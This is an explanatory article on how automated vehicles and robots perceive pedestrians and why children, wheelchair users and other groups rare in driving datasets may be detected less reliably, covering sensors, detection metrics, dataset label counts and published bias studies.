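# Safety of robots and automated vehicles around children, wheelchair users and other people rare in their training data

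## How robots and vehicles perceive people, and who is rare in their data

Driverless taxis, delivery robots and the carts that carry linen through hospitals move among people with nobody at the controls. To avoid hitting anyone, they must detect the people around them and estimate where those people are about to go. Engineers build both abilities mostly with machine learning. Human annotators mark the people in many recorded scenes, and a training program adjusts a model until its output matches the marks. Most of the people in those recordings are adults on foot. Children, wheelchair users, people on crutches and several other groups seldom appear, so the machines may be less safe around them.

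A model can perform poorly on people who are rare in its training data, but it can also perform well on them if they resemble people who are common in it. To tell which will happen, we need to know how a robot or vehicle gets from sensor data to braking.

### From sensor to brake

A seven-year-old girl walks out between two parked cars, 30 metres ahead of a vehicle run by an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that does all the driving within set limits. The vehicle's cameras, lidar and radar all detect her. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), which presents a public collection of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore, describes what each sensor contributes. Cameras capture edges, colour and lighting, which help to tell a child from a post, but judging distance from a flat image is hard. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections,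 which gives accurate three-dimensional positions, typically out to 50 to 150 metres, but much less information about what the object is. Radar reaches 200 to 300 metres and measures speed directly from the Doppler shift of the returning wave, but its returns are even sparser than lidar's and give less exact positions. Pedestrians are smaller and less reflective than cars, so they reflect fewer lidar points, and a child will usually reflect fewer than an adult.

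One type of sensor can also compensate for the weaknesses of another. On the night scenes in nuScenes, two camera-only detectors scored 55% and 58% lower than they did overall, while a lidar-only detector scored 36% lower. These figures are rough because night scenes contain few objects and are harder to annotate. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in American cities, pairs the cameras on its latest vehicles with short-range lidars that measure distances to the centimetre. It calls this critical near vulnerable road users, meaning people not enclosed in a vehicle.

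Perception turns these signals into a list of objects. For the girl, it should produce a position, a size, a class ("pedestrian") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Systems generally discard detections below a confidence threshold so that the car doesn't brake needlessly for things like shadows. Tracking then links her detections from one moment to the next, giving her a steady identity and a velocity. A common tool is the Kalman filter, which predicts her current position from her last position and speed, then combines the prediction with the new detection, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable.

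Prediction estimates where she will be over the next few seconds. The same past can lead to several futures, so the output should be a set of possible paths with probabilities, as Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*. For example, the model might assign a probability of 0.7 to her continuing to cross, 0.2 to her stopping and 0.1 to her turning back. They also point out that a child and an adult move differently, which the model must infer from context. Finally, planning discards the vehicle paths that could end in a collision and chooses a speed and course from the rest.

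Companies differ in how sharply they separate these stages. Abdel Madjid and colleagues contrast Waymo's modular design, whose components engineers can test one at a time, with Tesla's end-to-end model, which works from camera sequences. The contrast has since narrowed. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model that engineers train as a whole but that still outputs explicit objects. One component fuses camera, lidar and radar data, and another, which handles images and text together, interprets unusual scenes. A decoder predicts what other road users will do and generates the vehicle's own trajectory, which a separate onboard layer checks. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* likens the image-and-text component to the way Tesla and Wayve, a British developer, describe their systems. Tsui (2026),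 in *ML at Waymo*, still lists predictions about other road users and driving actions as distinct outputs. After a crash, an investigator can check such a system's logs to see whether the girl was on the object list, where the system predicted she would go, and what the vehicle did in response, whereas a purely end-to-end system leaves much less to inspect.

### Three ways to fail the same person

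Those questions correspond to three different failures, which call for different evidence and different repairs. People often conflate them by saying "the car didn't see her".

The simplest failure is a missed detection. If a girl's head and shoulders show above a car bonnet for only half a second, the detector's confidence score may stay below the threshold, and the system never adds her to its list of objects. It can miss a man in a powered wheelchair in the same way, because he sits lower than a standing adult, his legs don't form the walking shape common in the training data, and the chair hides part of his body.

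The system may also detect a person but misjudge how they will move. In nuScenes, moving pedestrians average 1.3 metres per second. If a predictor assigns that speed to the girl when she has just started to run at 3 metres per second, its prediction will be off by 3.4 metres after two seconds, about the width of a traffic lane. The man in the wheelchair might roll along the edge of the road because the pavement has no ramp, then turn across the road at the first dropped kerb. A model trained on walkers may give that turn almost no probability.

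The remaining failure is too little caution. The vehicle identifies the objects around it correctly and makes reasonable predictions, but still drives too fast or too close. With half a second to react and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car needs about 10 metres to stop from 30 km/h and about 16 metres from 40 km/h. If each car detects the girl 12 metres ahead, the slower one stops short of her and the faster one hits her at about 24 km/h. A vehicle could also pass the man in the wheelchair with half a metre of clearance. An adult on foot can step back from a vehicle that close, but he may not be able to.

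In practice, a failure at one stage can cause failures at later ones. If the detector finds the girl in only one frame out of three, the tracker has too little data to establish her speed, and the perception failure then appears in the logs as a bad prediction.

### How researchers score a detector

Most published evidence concerns detection and relies on a few measures. An annotator draws a *bounding box*, the smallest upright rectangle that encloses the person, and the detector outputs its own boxes. To decide whether two boxes match, researchers compute the *intersection over union* (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Padilla, Passos and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparative Analysis of Object Detection Metrics with a Companion Open-Source Toolkit*, give 50% and 75% as the usual thresholds for a match. Studies of pedestrian detection normally use 50%.

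If the girl's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector returns a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and the union is 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000. The IoU is 60%, which counts as a match. If the box is 15 pixels off, the IoU drops to 45%, which counts as a miss. For an adult box twice as wide and twice as high, the same 15-pixel error leaves an IoU of 68%, so the rule is stricter for small boxes. The result also depends on what the annotator chose to enclose. If the label covers the man and his whole wheelchair, 100 by 130 pixels, and the detector boxes only his upper body, 60 by 80, the IoU is 37%, and he is counted as undetected although the detector located him.

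The *miss rate* is the share of labelled people whom the detector fails to find. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, write it as

miss rate = 1 − TP / (TP + FN)

where TP (true positives) counts the people found and FN (false negatives) the people not found. If a detector finds 30 of 40 labelled children, its miss rate is 1 − 30/40 = 25%. False alarms don't enter into it. As Padilla and colleagues observe, a detector that drew boxes of every size at every point of the image would find every object.

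*Average precision* (AP) closes that loophole by combining recall, the share of labelled people found, with precision, the share of the detector's boxes that are correct. Suppose a test set contains four wheelchair users and a detector outputs five boxes which, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right, wrong. The three correct boxes raise recall to 25%, 50% and then 75%. Precision at those three steps, counting every box so far, is 100%, 100% and 75%. The detector misses the fourth person, so the last quarter of the recall scale adds nothing to the score. AP is the area under the step plot of precision against recall, which here is 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 75 + 0.25 × 0, or about 69 out of 100.

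An AP figure is hard to interpret without knowing the rule used to match detections to real objects. In a worked example by Padilla and colleagues, the same twelve output boxes score 89.58 at a 50% overlap threshold and 50.97 at 75%. The nuScenes benchmark instead matches detections by the distance on the ground between the predicted and true centres, averaging over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. Caesar and colleagues chose this partly because a pedestrian takes up so little ground that a small position error can reduce the overlap to zero. The benchmark also scores pedestrians only out to 40 metres, as *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) notes, so it doesn't measure whether a system detects a child at 60 metres.

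None of these numbers measures how well a detector works for a group that has no label of its own. Suppose 30 of 1,000 pedestrians are children, and a detector misses 10% of the adults and 40% of the children. Its overall miss rate is 10.9%. If it missed only 10% of the children, the overall rate would be 10%.

### How people go missing from the data

A *rare group* is one that makes up a small share of the examples a system was trained or tested on, whatever its share of the population. The groups covered here are children, users of mobility aids (wheelchairs, mobility scooters, walkers, crutches and canes), blind and deaf pedestrians, older people, and people who are lying down or crouching. These groups are rare for different reasons.

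Some groups are rare in training data because there are few of them on the road. *PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026), a set of images of people with mobility aids, describes them as a small fraction of road users. Children are numerous, but they are recorded only if they are on the street when the recording car passes. The nuScenes team drove through five districts of Boston and Singapore, two cities they chose for their dense and difficult traffic, and then selected 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds by hand. Such a collection can include a school gate at closing time only if the car happens to pass it then. Cameras also record few wheelchair users on streets without dropped kerbs, because few can get there.

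Other people appear in the images, but the labels don't identify them. Liu and colleagues list six widely used driving datasets that do not distinguish pedestrians with mobility aids from those without. According to *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, by Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), even specialised datasets record only that a wheelchair is present, although wheelchairs vary a good deal in frame, propulsion and appearance. Older people are not identified when annotators label everyone as "child" or "adult", as Li and colleagues did. Deafness is harder to label because even careful annotators usually cannot see it in an image.

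Benchmarks can also hide rare groups by merging or dropping classes. The nuScenes annotators labelled 23 classes, including child, wheelchair and stroller. For the detection contest, the organisers combined similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000 labels. They merged "child" into "pedestrian". They put wheelchairs, strollers and personal mobility devices into "void", so detecting these does not affect a contestant's score. Size filters have a similar effect. Li and colleagues followed common practice and labelled only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed, a rule that can exclude a child but keep an adult standing at the same spot.

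Researchers have built datasets to fill this gap, but the datasets have limitations. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) points out that one collection of more than 17,000 images of people with mobility aids comes from hospitals and other indoor settings. This limits its use outdoors, so it suits a hospital robot better than a car. Another dataset, PMMA, shows people outdoors, but they are graduate students acting as mobility aid users.

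### Why scarcity can do harm, and why it need not

Training usually minimises average error over all examples. If a group makes up a share *p* of them, then

average error = (1 − p) × error on everyone else + p × error on the group

If the rare group makes up 1% of the data (*p* = 1%), halving its error from 0.8 to 0.4 lowers the average error by 0.004. Reducing everyone else's error from 0.2 to 0.196 lowers it by almost the same amount. Where the model cannot improve on both, minimising the average therefore does little to favour the rare group. A large enough model may fit both, but a few dozen wheelchair users in the training data can't cover the range of chairs, postures and companions it will encounter in use. Engineers can give rare examples more weight or repeat them during training, but only if the data identifies which examples are rare.

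In the early nuScenes results, rarity was one of several reasons that detectors scored poorly on some classes. The dataset's most common class has about 10,000 times as many labels as its least common. PointPillars, a lidar-only detector, scored an average precision (AP) of 68 on cars and 60 on pedestrians, the two most common classes, but 4 on construction vehicles and 1 on bicycles. The choice of sensor and the bicycles' locations also mattered a great deal. A camera-only detector scored 24.5 on the same bicycles, and the PointPillars score rose from 1 to 30 when Caesar and colleagues counted only objects on roads and pavements, which left out many parked and half-hidden bicycles.

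Children may also be hard to detect for reasons other than their rarity in training data. Li and colleagues found that eight detectors missed children more often than adults, and suggest small image size as a possible cause. Adding more pictures of children would not change how small a distant child appears. *From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning*, a review of camera methods by Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), lists other difficulties unrelated to the number of training examples: a wheelchair user's low profile, and canes, walkers and strollers that distort or hide the body's outline.

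There are also good reasons to expect a model to detect people who are rare in its training data. A child has a head, a torso and two walking legs, so some of what a network has learned about these from adults carries over. A person lying in the road looks much less like a walking adult. Newer detectors that take a text description as input are trained on far broader collections of images and captions. Zhang and colleagues report that one of them, Grounding DINO, can find wheelchair users without retraining.

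Lidar reflects off a wheelchair even if no wheelchair was labelled in the training data. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a typical arrangement in which a learned lidar detector identifies vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists while, in parallel, the raw lidar returns fill in an occupancy grid, a map of which patches of ground are free. The planner checks its path against the grid, so the vehicle can brake for a solid object that the detector failed to classify. The grid helps less with prediction, because an occupied patch with no class attached gives the predictor little information about how the object will move. If the system treats the man in the wheelchair as a static obstacle, one of the confusions that Zhang and colleagues list, it will plan a path around his current position without accounting for where he is going.

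## Who appears in public driving datasets

In most public driving datasets, the annotators recorded only "pedestrian", so nobody can look up how many children or wheelchair users appear. The main exception is nuScenes, whose labels separate seven kinds of people.

### The nuScenes count

The data card *NuScenes Dataset* reproduces the publisher's label table, which lists 1.17 million boxes. Of these, 222,164 mark people or the devices that carry them. Scale AI, whose annotators drew the boxes, gives the same figure for adults as the table.

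| Label | Boxes | Share of people labelled | Lidar points per box | Class in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 208,240 | 93.7% | 10.4 | pedestrian |
| Construction worker | 9,161 | 4.1% | 15.2 | pedestrian |
| Child | 2,066 | 0.93% | 4.7 | pedestrian |
| Stroller | 1,072 | 0.48% | 8.2 | ignored |
| Police officer | 727 | 0.33% | 12.6 | pedestrian |
| Wheelchair | 503 | 0.23% | 24.2 | ignored |
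| Personal mobility device | 395 | 0.18% | 22.1 | ignored |

These are counts of labelled boxes, and the number of different people is much smaller. Annotators labelled two frames a second in 20-second scenes, so someone who stays in view throughout gets about 40 boxes. The 503 wheelchair boxes could therefore come from as few as 13 wheelchairs, and the 2,066 child boxes from about 50 children. The numbers are probably higher because most people pass out of view sooner, but a few people can still change these percentages substantially.

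The average child box contains fewer than five lidar points, less than half the adult figure, though distance as well as body size may contribute to the difference. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective by members of the nuScenes team, reports that the team discarded any box with no lidar or radar points because it probably marked a hidden or distant object. This rule probably removed a larger share of the children than of the adults, because an object that reflects five points on average will drop to zero more often than one that reflects ten.

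Annotators labelled posture separately, marking 13,939 pedestrian boxes, about 6%, as "sitting or lying down". The label combines the two postures, so it can't be used to count people lying in the road.

Some later papers overlook these labels. *X World* (2021), which deals with the shortage of data on people with disabilities, describes such people as entirely absent from large-scale collections, and Liu and colleagues include nuScenes among the datasets that do not distinguish people with mobility aids. Both descriptions are more accurate for the nuScenes benchmark than for the data.

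### How a good pedestrian score can hide missed children

For the nuScenes detection contest, Caesar and colleagues merged adults, children, construction workers and police officers into one "pedestrian" class. Children make up 0.94% of its 220,194 boxes. A detector that finds 90% of the others but no children still finds 89.2% of the class, a loss of less than one percentage point. The headline score averages ten classes, which reduces the loss by another factor of ten, and missing a stroller or a wheelchair does not lower the score.

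Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023) make the same criticism of the merged class in *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion*. When they trained a standard lidar detector with "child" as a separate class, it scored an AP of 0.1 on children. But that figure counts a child labelled "adult" as an error, and they agree that mislabelling a child this way is much better than not detecting the child.

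The single score was meant to make contestants work on every class, including buses and bicycles. According to Fong and colleagues, the older KITTI benchmark listed each class and difficulty level separately, and most researchers compared only their results on cars of medium difficulty. Averaging over all classes still gives contestants no separate incentive to detect a group that the organisers had already merged into a larger class. This would be easy to fix, because the original labels for the training and validation scenes are public, and anyone with a detector can use them to compute its miss rate on the child boxes alone.

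### Which other datasets have a label for them

| Dataset | Labels for people | Child label | Wheelchair label |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | pedestrian, sitting person, cyclist | none | none |
| Cityscapes (CityPersons labels) | pedestrian, rider, sitting person, unusual posture | none | none |
| BDD100K | pedestrian, rider | none | none |
| Waymo Open | pedestrian, cyclist | none | none |
| nuScenes | the seven listed above | 2,066 boxes | 503 boxes |
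| Argoverse 2 | pedestrian, bicyclist, motorcyclist, other rider, traffic director, plus stroller and wheelchair | none | at least 6,000 boxes |

Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023) built *Argoverse 2* to provide enough examples of rare objects, including strollers and wheelchairs, for training and testing. It has 30 classes, 26 of them with at least 6,000 boxes. Argoverse's *Sensor Dataset* guide ranks strollers 22nd and wheelchairs 26th by frequency. The wheelchair count looks far larger than that of nuScenes partly because Argoverse labels ten frames a second. At two frames a second, 6,000 boxes would be 1,200. The wheelchair class also includes slow seated scooters. A child on foot is labelled only as a "pedestrian", and anyone more than five metres from the drivable area, such as a child at the far end of a front garden, gets no label.

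A driving dataset can include wheelchair users and other rarely seen people without labelling them as such. For *SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026), annotators searched 423,798 images from 11 datasets, including KITTI, Cityscapes, BDD100K and nuScenes, for 90 rare classes. The work took eight months, at more than a minute per image. In the training and validation images, they found 75 of the 90 classes in Cityscapes and 80 in BDD100K. The original labels do not identify most of these classes. The 90 classes include wheelchairs, strollers, rollators (wheeled walkers) and people with sticks or crutches, but not children. The "sticks or crutches" class combines hikers with poles, injured people on crutches and blind people with canes, so even this search doesn't provide a count of blind pedestrians.

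### Auditing people who have no label

If a dataset labels people only as "pedestrian", an auditor has to go back to the images and judge each person by eye. *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues, 2023) is the largest such audit described here. Five annotators recorded age, sex, skin tone and means of transport for about 90,000 people in six datasets. They first labelled a small set of images together in one room and talked through their differences. Each then labelled the same 5,400 people independently to test how well they agreed, and afterwards they divided up the rest.

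| Dataset | People large enough to audit | Child | Age unknown | Wheelchair user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 32% | 2.71% | 4.13% | 0% |
| Tsinghua-Daimler (mainly cyclists) | 50% | 0.32% | 1.40% | 0% |
| CityPersons | 31% | 2.34% | 5.85% | 0.05% |
| EuroCity Persons | 26% | 1.32% | 3.20% | 0.09% |
| BDD100K | 10% | 0.94% | 3.64% | 0.08% |
| nuImages (from the nuScenes team) | 17% | 0.95% | 2.72% | 0.04% |

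Applied to the number of people the auditors planned to label in each dataset, these percentages imply roughly 1,100 children and 60 wheelchair users among the 90,000. The child share in nuImages almost matches the 0.93% in nuScenes. The wheelchair user share is about a fifth of the nuScenes figure, but a gap of that size is to be expected with so few individuals.

The audit's figures for age are softer than they look. In every dataset, the annotators marked more people "unknown" than "child". If all the unknowns in nuImages were children, the true share would be 3.7%. Agreement between annotators was 94.7% on age, but since nearly everyone is an adult, people who answered "adult" almost every time would agree nearly as often. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

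κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where P is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance. For age, P is 94.7% and Pₑ is 90.9%, so κ is only 0.42. It was 0.49 for skin tone and 0.84 for means of transport. Setting aside "unknown" answers, the five annotators still split between "child" and "adult" on 50 people. A sample of 5,400 with about 1% children contains only 50 or 60 of them, so the disputed cases were almost as numerous as the children.

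Excluding small figures causes a larger distortion. Their attributes are hard to judge, so Fernández Llorca and colleagues considered only people whose box covered at least 6,000 pixels, which excluded 79% of labelled people. Because the area of a box shrinks with the square of distance, a child 1.2 metres tall falls below this limit at 71% (1.2/1.7) of the distance at which a 1.7-metre adult of the same proportions does. If people are spread evenly over the ground, the child would be counted in only about half the area (0.71²) that the adult would, so the limit would roughly halve the measured share of children. Li and colleagues, who kept people down to 50 pixels tall, found 591 children among some 20,000 people in three of the same datasets, or about 3%. This is higher than the audit's figure for any of the three, as expected if the size limit removes children, although the two teams also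 used different annotators and instructions.

Some groups cannot appear in such an audit. The annotators had no category for older people, whom they could not reliably tell from younger adults at this resolution. They could label a person's means of transport only as walking, wheelchair, bicycle or personal mobility device, so they counted someone with a walker or a white cane as an ordinary pedestrian. Annotators also cannot see deafness, dementia, autism, or low vision in someone without a cane. Several publishers also blur faces to protect privacy, which removes one of the better clues to age.

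### Population share and street share

Roughly a tenth of the residents of Boston and Singapore are young enough for an annotator to call them children. Set against the 0.93% in nuScenes, that suggests that the dataset under-represents children about tenfold. But a car meets only the people who are on the street when it passes. Suppose that children are 10% of residents and spend 10 minutes a day walking beside the roads on the car's route, while adults spend 30. The children's share of the people in view would be

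(0.1 × 10) / (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 30) = 3.6%

and the shortfall would be fourfold. With different routes or hours it could vanish or grow. Street exposure is therefore the better comparison, but measuring it means counting pedestrians by age and mobility aid on the same streets at the same times, and dataset papers rarely include such a count. Even that count would leave out the wheelchair users whom missing dropped kerbs keep away.

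The publishers' choice of scenes further complicates the comparison. Like the nuScenes team, Wilson and colleagues chose their scenes by hand. They deliberately favoured crowded scenes with under-represented objects, so rare groups may make up a larger share of the people in these datasets than of people on the street. For nuImages, the nuScenes team used software to select about three-quarters of the images, favouring those with rare classes and those on which a detector was uncertain, and drew the rest at random. Counting children and wheelchair users in the random quarter alone would best approximate their share of people on the street, at least for the places and times that the team drove.

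### What companies hold privately

A model learns more from the number and variety of its examples than from their share of the dataset, and public datasets are small. The nuScenes dataset contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, or about five and a half hours of driving. A company with 1,000 vehicles on the road could record that much in 20 seconds. Over a year, its fleet would pass many children and wheelchair users, even if their share stayed at a fraction of a percent.

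Those people help to train a detector only if someone finds them in the recordings. Embacher and colleagues, several of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, argue that the difficulty has moved from collecting data to finding the relevant part of it. They tested whether existing image-search models could replace their eight months of manual work. Each model ranked all the test images by how well they matched a description such as "pedestrian with sticks or crutches", and the researchers scored the rankings by average precision. The best model averaged 14 out of 100 over all classes, with 15 on the group of classes that includes wheelchairs and strollers and 10 on the group that includes people with sticks or crutches. Training one of the weaker models on the new labels raised its average from 9 to 12. Companies may have better search tools, but these results make it unsafe to assume that a large archive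 has yielded many labelled images of wheelchair users.

Public datasets may differ from the data companies use internally. Waymo's open dataset has a single pedestrian class, but the company may well use finer labels internally. Bosch has a radar dataset that Fong and colleagues describe as more than 100 times larger than others of its type, but it is not available to the general public. The audits therefore describe the data behind much of the published research on detectors, and outsiders cannot tell how far they apply to the vehicles now carrying passengers. They apply even less to household robots, which encounter crawling infants and people lying on the floor from a metre or two away.

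## How often image detectors miss children and other groups

*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) compared how often 33 detection methods missed children and adults in the INRIA Person Dataset, a collection of photographs from streets and other urban places. A public benchmark already held the methods' output, so Brandão only had to label the people in the test images as children or adults and recalculate the scores. The 24 best methods, those with miss rates below 30%, all missed children more often than adults. Their miss rate for children was on average 7 percentage points higher, or about 1.4 times the rate for adults.

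The agreement between methods is limited evidence because all of them were tested on the same children. About 41 of the 589 people (7%) were children. If a few of them stood where they were hard to detect, every method would tend to miss them. Brandão's significance test treats each method as a separate observation, so it measures how consistently the methods favour adults on these photographs and is weak evidence about other photographs. The methods are also old. Only two of the 33 were deep neural networks, now the standard kind, and their gap was larger than average, at 11 points.

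The most accurate method in the comparison missed children 1.83 times as often as adults. It still missed fewer children than the second most accurate method, so someone choosing a detector to protect children might well pick one that misses children much more often than adults.

### Skin tone and the fit of the box

*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) compared detection of lighter- and darker-skinned pedestrians in the BDD100K driving dataset. It included only people whose labeled boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels, because skin tone was hard to judge in smaller ones. When a detection had to overlap the labeled box by 75% to count, the mean AP (average precision) across eight detectors was 67.1 for lighter-skinned people and 55.9 for darker-skinned people. At the usual 50%, the scores were 92.0 and 91.4.

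So the detectors found the two groups about equally well but drew looser boxes around darker-skinned people. A loose box locates a person less exactly, but a car can usually still use it to brake. Part of the looseness may come from the labels. The detectors were trained on a collection whose annotators generally left umbrellas and suitcases outside a person's box, whereas BDD100K's annotators often included them. For a detector trained on BDD100K, the gap at 75% overlap was smaller, 59.8 against 53.5.

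The test images contained 100 darker-skinned people who were large enough in the frame to include. Wilson and colleagues calculated that they could estimate the group's AP only to within 17 points from this sample, and that confirming a 5-point gap would take about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people. In the training data, lighter-skinned people outnumbered darker-skinned people by 3.5 to 1. To compensate, the researchers tripled the weight on darker-skinned people during training. This raised the strict score for darker-skinned people from 53.5 to 58.3, but the score for lighter-skinned people also rose, from 59.8 to 63.4, so most of the gap remained.

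### Eight detectors and 591 children

The largest comparison by age is *Bias Behind the Wheel*, in which Li and colleagues ran eight detectors on 8,311 images from four datasets: CityPersons, the day and night parts of EuroCity Persons (counted separately), and BDD100K. Four of the detectors are general object detectors and four specialise in pedestrians. Two annotators labelled 19,524 adults and 591 children, and a third person settled disagreements. The two annotators' agreement on age, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.83 to 0.93 across the datasets, where 1 is perfect.

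| Detector | Type | Children missed | Adults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | general | 26% | 5% |
| Cascade R-CNN | general | 27% | 5% |
| YOLOX | general | 42% | 13% |
| RetinaNet | general | 44% | 14% |
| MGAN | pedestrian | 47% | 34% |
| CSP | pedestrian | 50% | 38% |
| ALFNet | pedestrian | 53% | 37% |
| PRNet | pedestrian | 61% | 45% |

On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of the children and 23.75% of the adults, a gap of 20.14 percentage points, but results varied widely between detectors. Faster R-CNN missed 26.06% of children and 5.24% of adults, so it missed children five times as often. PRNet missed 61.25% of children and 44.69% of adults, so it missed children 1.4 times as often. PRNet is much fairer by this ratio, but Faster R-CNN is far safer for children, since it missed a smaller share of them than PRNet did even of adults.

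The sample is large enough to establish the gap. For Faster R-CNN, the gap is 21 percentage points, and the margin of error for the 591 children is about 3.5 points either way. In the first version of the paper, all eight detectors missed children more often than adults in all four datasets, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset.

The absolute miss rates depend heavily on the confidence threshold. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested some of the same designs on another part of EuroCity Persons and varied the threshold. ALFNet missed 7% of people when every box counted and 61% when only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.75 did. Cascade R-CNN's miss rate rose from 1% to 11%. Lowering the threshold could therefore help detectors find many of the missed children, but the vehicle would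 also brake more often for things that aren't there.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the gap arose because their test images contained too few children. They discarded adults at random until a fifth remained, and the gap persisted, which rules out unequal group sizes in the test as the cause. Because they used the same detectors throughout, this check doesn't show whether a shortage of children in the training data caused the misses.

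### Night, rain and small numbers

The average gap between children and adults was 22.45 points by day and 25.48 at night, which the researchers describe as an increase in bias. The percentages in their results fit a total of 71 children at night, 68 of them from a single dataset. Faster R-CNN missed 33.80% of these, or 24 children. The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion *p* measured on *n* people is

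1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.338 × 0.662 / 71) ≈ 0.11

or 11 points either way, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 45%. A night-time gap of 25 points is too large to be an accident of sampling. The 3-point increase from day to night is well within the margin.

The rain results are based on even fewer people. Every miss rate for children in rain is a multiple of 5%, as it would be with 20 children. The average age gap was almost the same in rain (21.57 points) as in dry weather (21.28 points). Three of the four pedestrian detectors no longer had a statistically significant gap in rain, and Li and colleagues suggest that rain may reduce bias. With so few children, though, a detector can miss them far more often than adults without the difference reaching significance. PRNet's gap in rain, for example, was 22 points.

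### The skin-tone figure that did not survive revision

Many people know this study for a different result, a 7.52% disparity in detection between light- and dark-skinned pedestrians. IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Cars May Be Biased Against Skin Color, Children* (2023) reported that figure in August 2023, and King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023) put the finding in its headline. Government Technology's *Are driverless cars less effective at spotting kids and people of color?* repeated it and answered the question in its title with "It appears so." The OECD's *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems* (2023) added the claim to an international record of AI incidents and hazards.

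The figure came from the first version of the paper, and two detectors accounted for nearly all of it. YOLOX missed 8% of light-skinned people and 39% of dark-skinned people, and RetinaNet missed 11% and 39%. The average gap across the other six detectors was about a quarter of a percentage point. In the revised paper, the average gap across all eight is 0.44 points, which is not statistically significant. Some detectors miss light-skinned people more often, by small but statistically significant margins. YOLOX now misses fewer than 5% of dark-skinned people at every level of image contrast. A change that large suggests something was wrong with the original runs of YOLOX and RetinaNet.

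The age gap barely changed in the revision, from 19.67 points to 20.14. The gender gap was about 1 point in both versions. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), a separate audit of bias in image data and models, had similar results for skin tone and gender with a newer detector, YOLO11. YOLO11 detected between about 82% and 83% of people in every group compared, with a slightly higher share for people with darker skin.

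### Is it the child or the size of the image?

Li and colleagues attribute the age gap to children appearing smaller in images. They plotted the sizes of the bounding boxes and found that both children and the people detectors miss tend to have small ones. This is consistent with their explanation, but the same pattern could appear if detectors had trouble with children at any image size.

An invented example shows how far size alone could go. Suppose a detector misses 40% of people in small boxes and 10% in large ones, whatever their age. If 30% of adults and 70% of children have small boxes, it misses

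adults: 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10% = 19%

children: 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 10% = 31%

The gap is 12 points, even though the detector treats a child and an adult of the same size in the image alike. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare children and adults of the same height in pixels. Neither Brandão nor Li and colleagues did this. Both excluded the smallest figures, but a larger share of the remaining children than of the remaining adults would still be just above the minimum height. The comparison wouldn't need new images, because Li and colleagues have published their labels.

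The outcome would affect the choice of remedy. If the gap disappeared at equal height, higher-resolution cameras would help children more than adding pictures of children to the training data. If the gap remained, the cause would have to be body shape, posture, clothing or a lack of examples. The cause makes no difference to a child in the road, because even a detector limited only by size would find a child later than an adult.

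*Descriptor* (2026), which presents a set of thermal images of road scenes, takes 50 metres as the distance at which a car travelling at 100 km/h must detect a pedestrian to brake in time. At that distance, a child one metre tall is 16.5 pixels high on one of its two cameras and 23.3 on the other. On the sharper camera, the child would reach 50 pixels, the minimum in Li and colleagues' test, only at about 23 metres. Their test therefore leaves out many of the distant children whom a fast car most needs to detect.

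Some evidence suggests that size is the main cause. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) used Carla, a driving simulator in which researchers can vary one attribute at a time. Body size produced the largest disparity of the attributes compared, but that disparity disappeared for pedestrians close to the vehicle. Accuracy fell with distance for people of all sizes. The simulator has only a small set of pedestrian figures, so the result covers far less variety than a real street.

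Two other studies suggest that more data alone won't close the gap. In one of them, *Robust Self-Trained Person Detection for Vulnerable Road Users*, Kogure, Watabe and colleagues pre-trained a detector on 9.7 million boxes, largely labelled by a model. Miss rates improved by up to 9.2% for adults, 8.5% for children and 6.5% for elderly people, so children gained no more than adults. The study tested adding more data on people in general, and adding data on children specifically might help more.

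The other study, *LTV-YOLO* (Jirjees, Ikram and colleagues, 2026), did raise the share of children. It recorded about 10,000 thermal images in which half of the people were children. Four current lightweight detectors scored between 81 and 85 on these images, compared with 96 to 99 on two general thermal datasets. The team's own detector, designed for small figures, scored 91. These detectors had trained on a balanced mixture, so a shortage of children is unlikely to explain their lower scores. But the new images include snowfall and small, distant adults, and the study doesn't score children and adults separately, so the difference between datasets doesn't measure how much worse the detectors are at finding children than adults.

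### Posture, hidden legs and newer detectors

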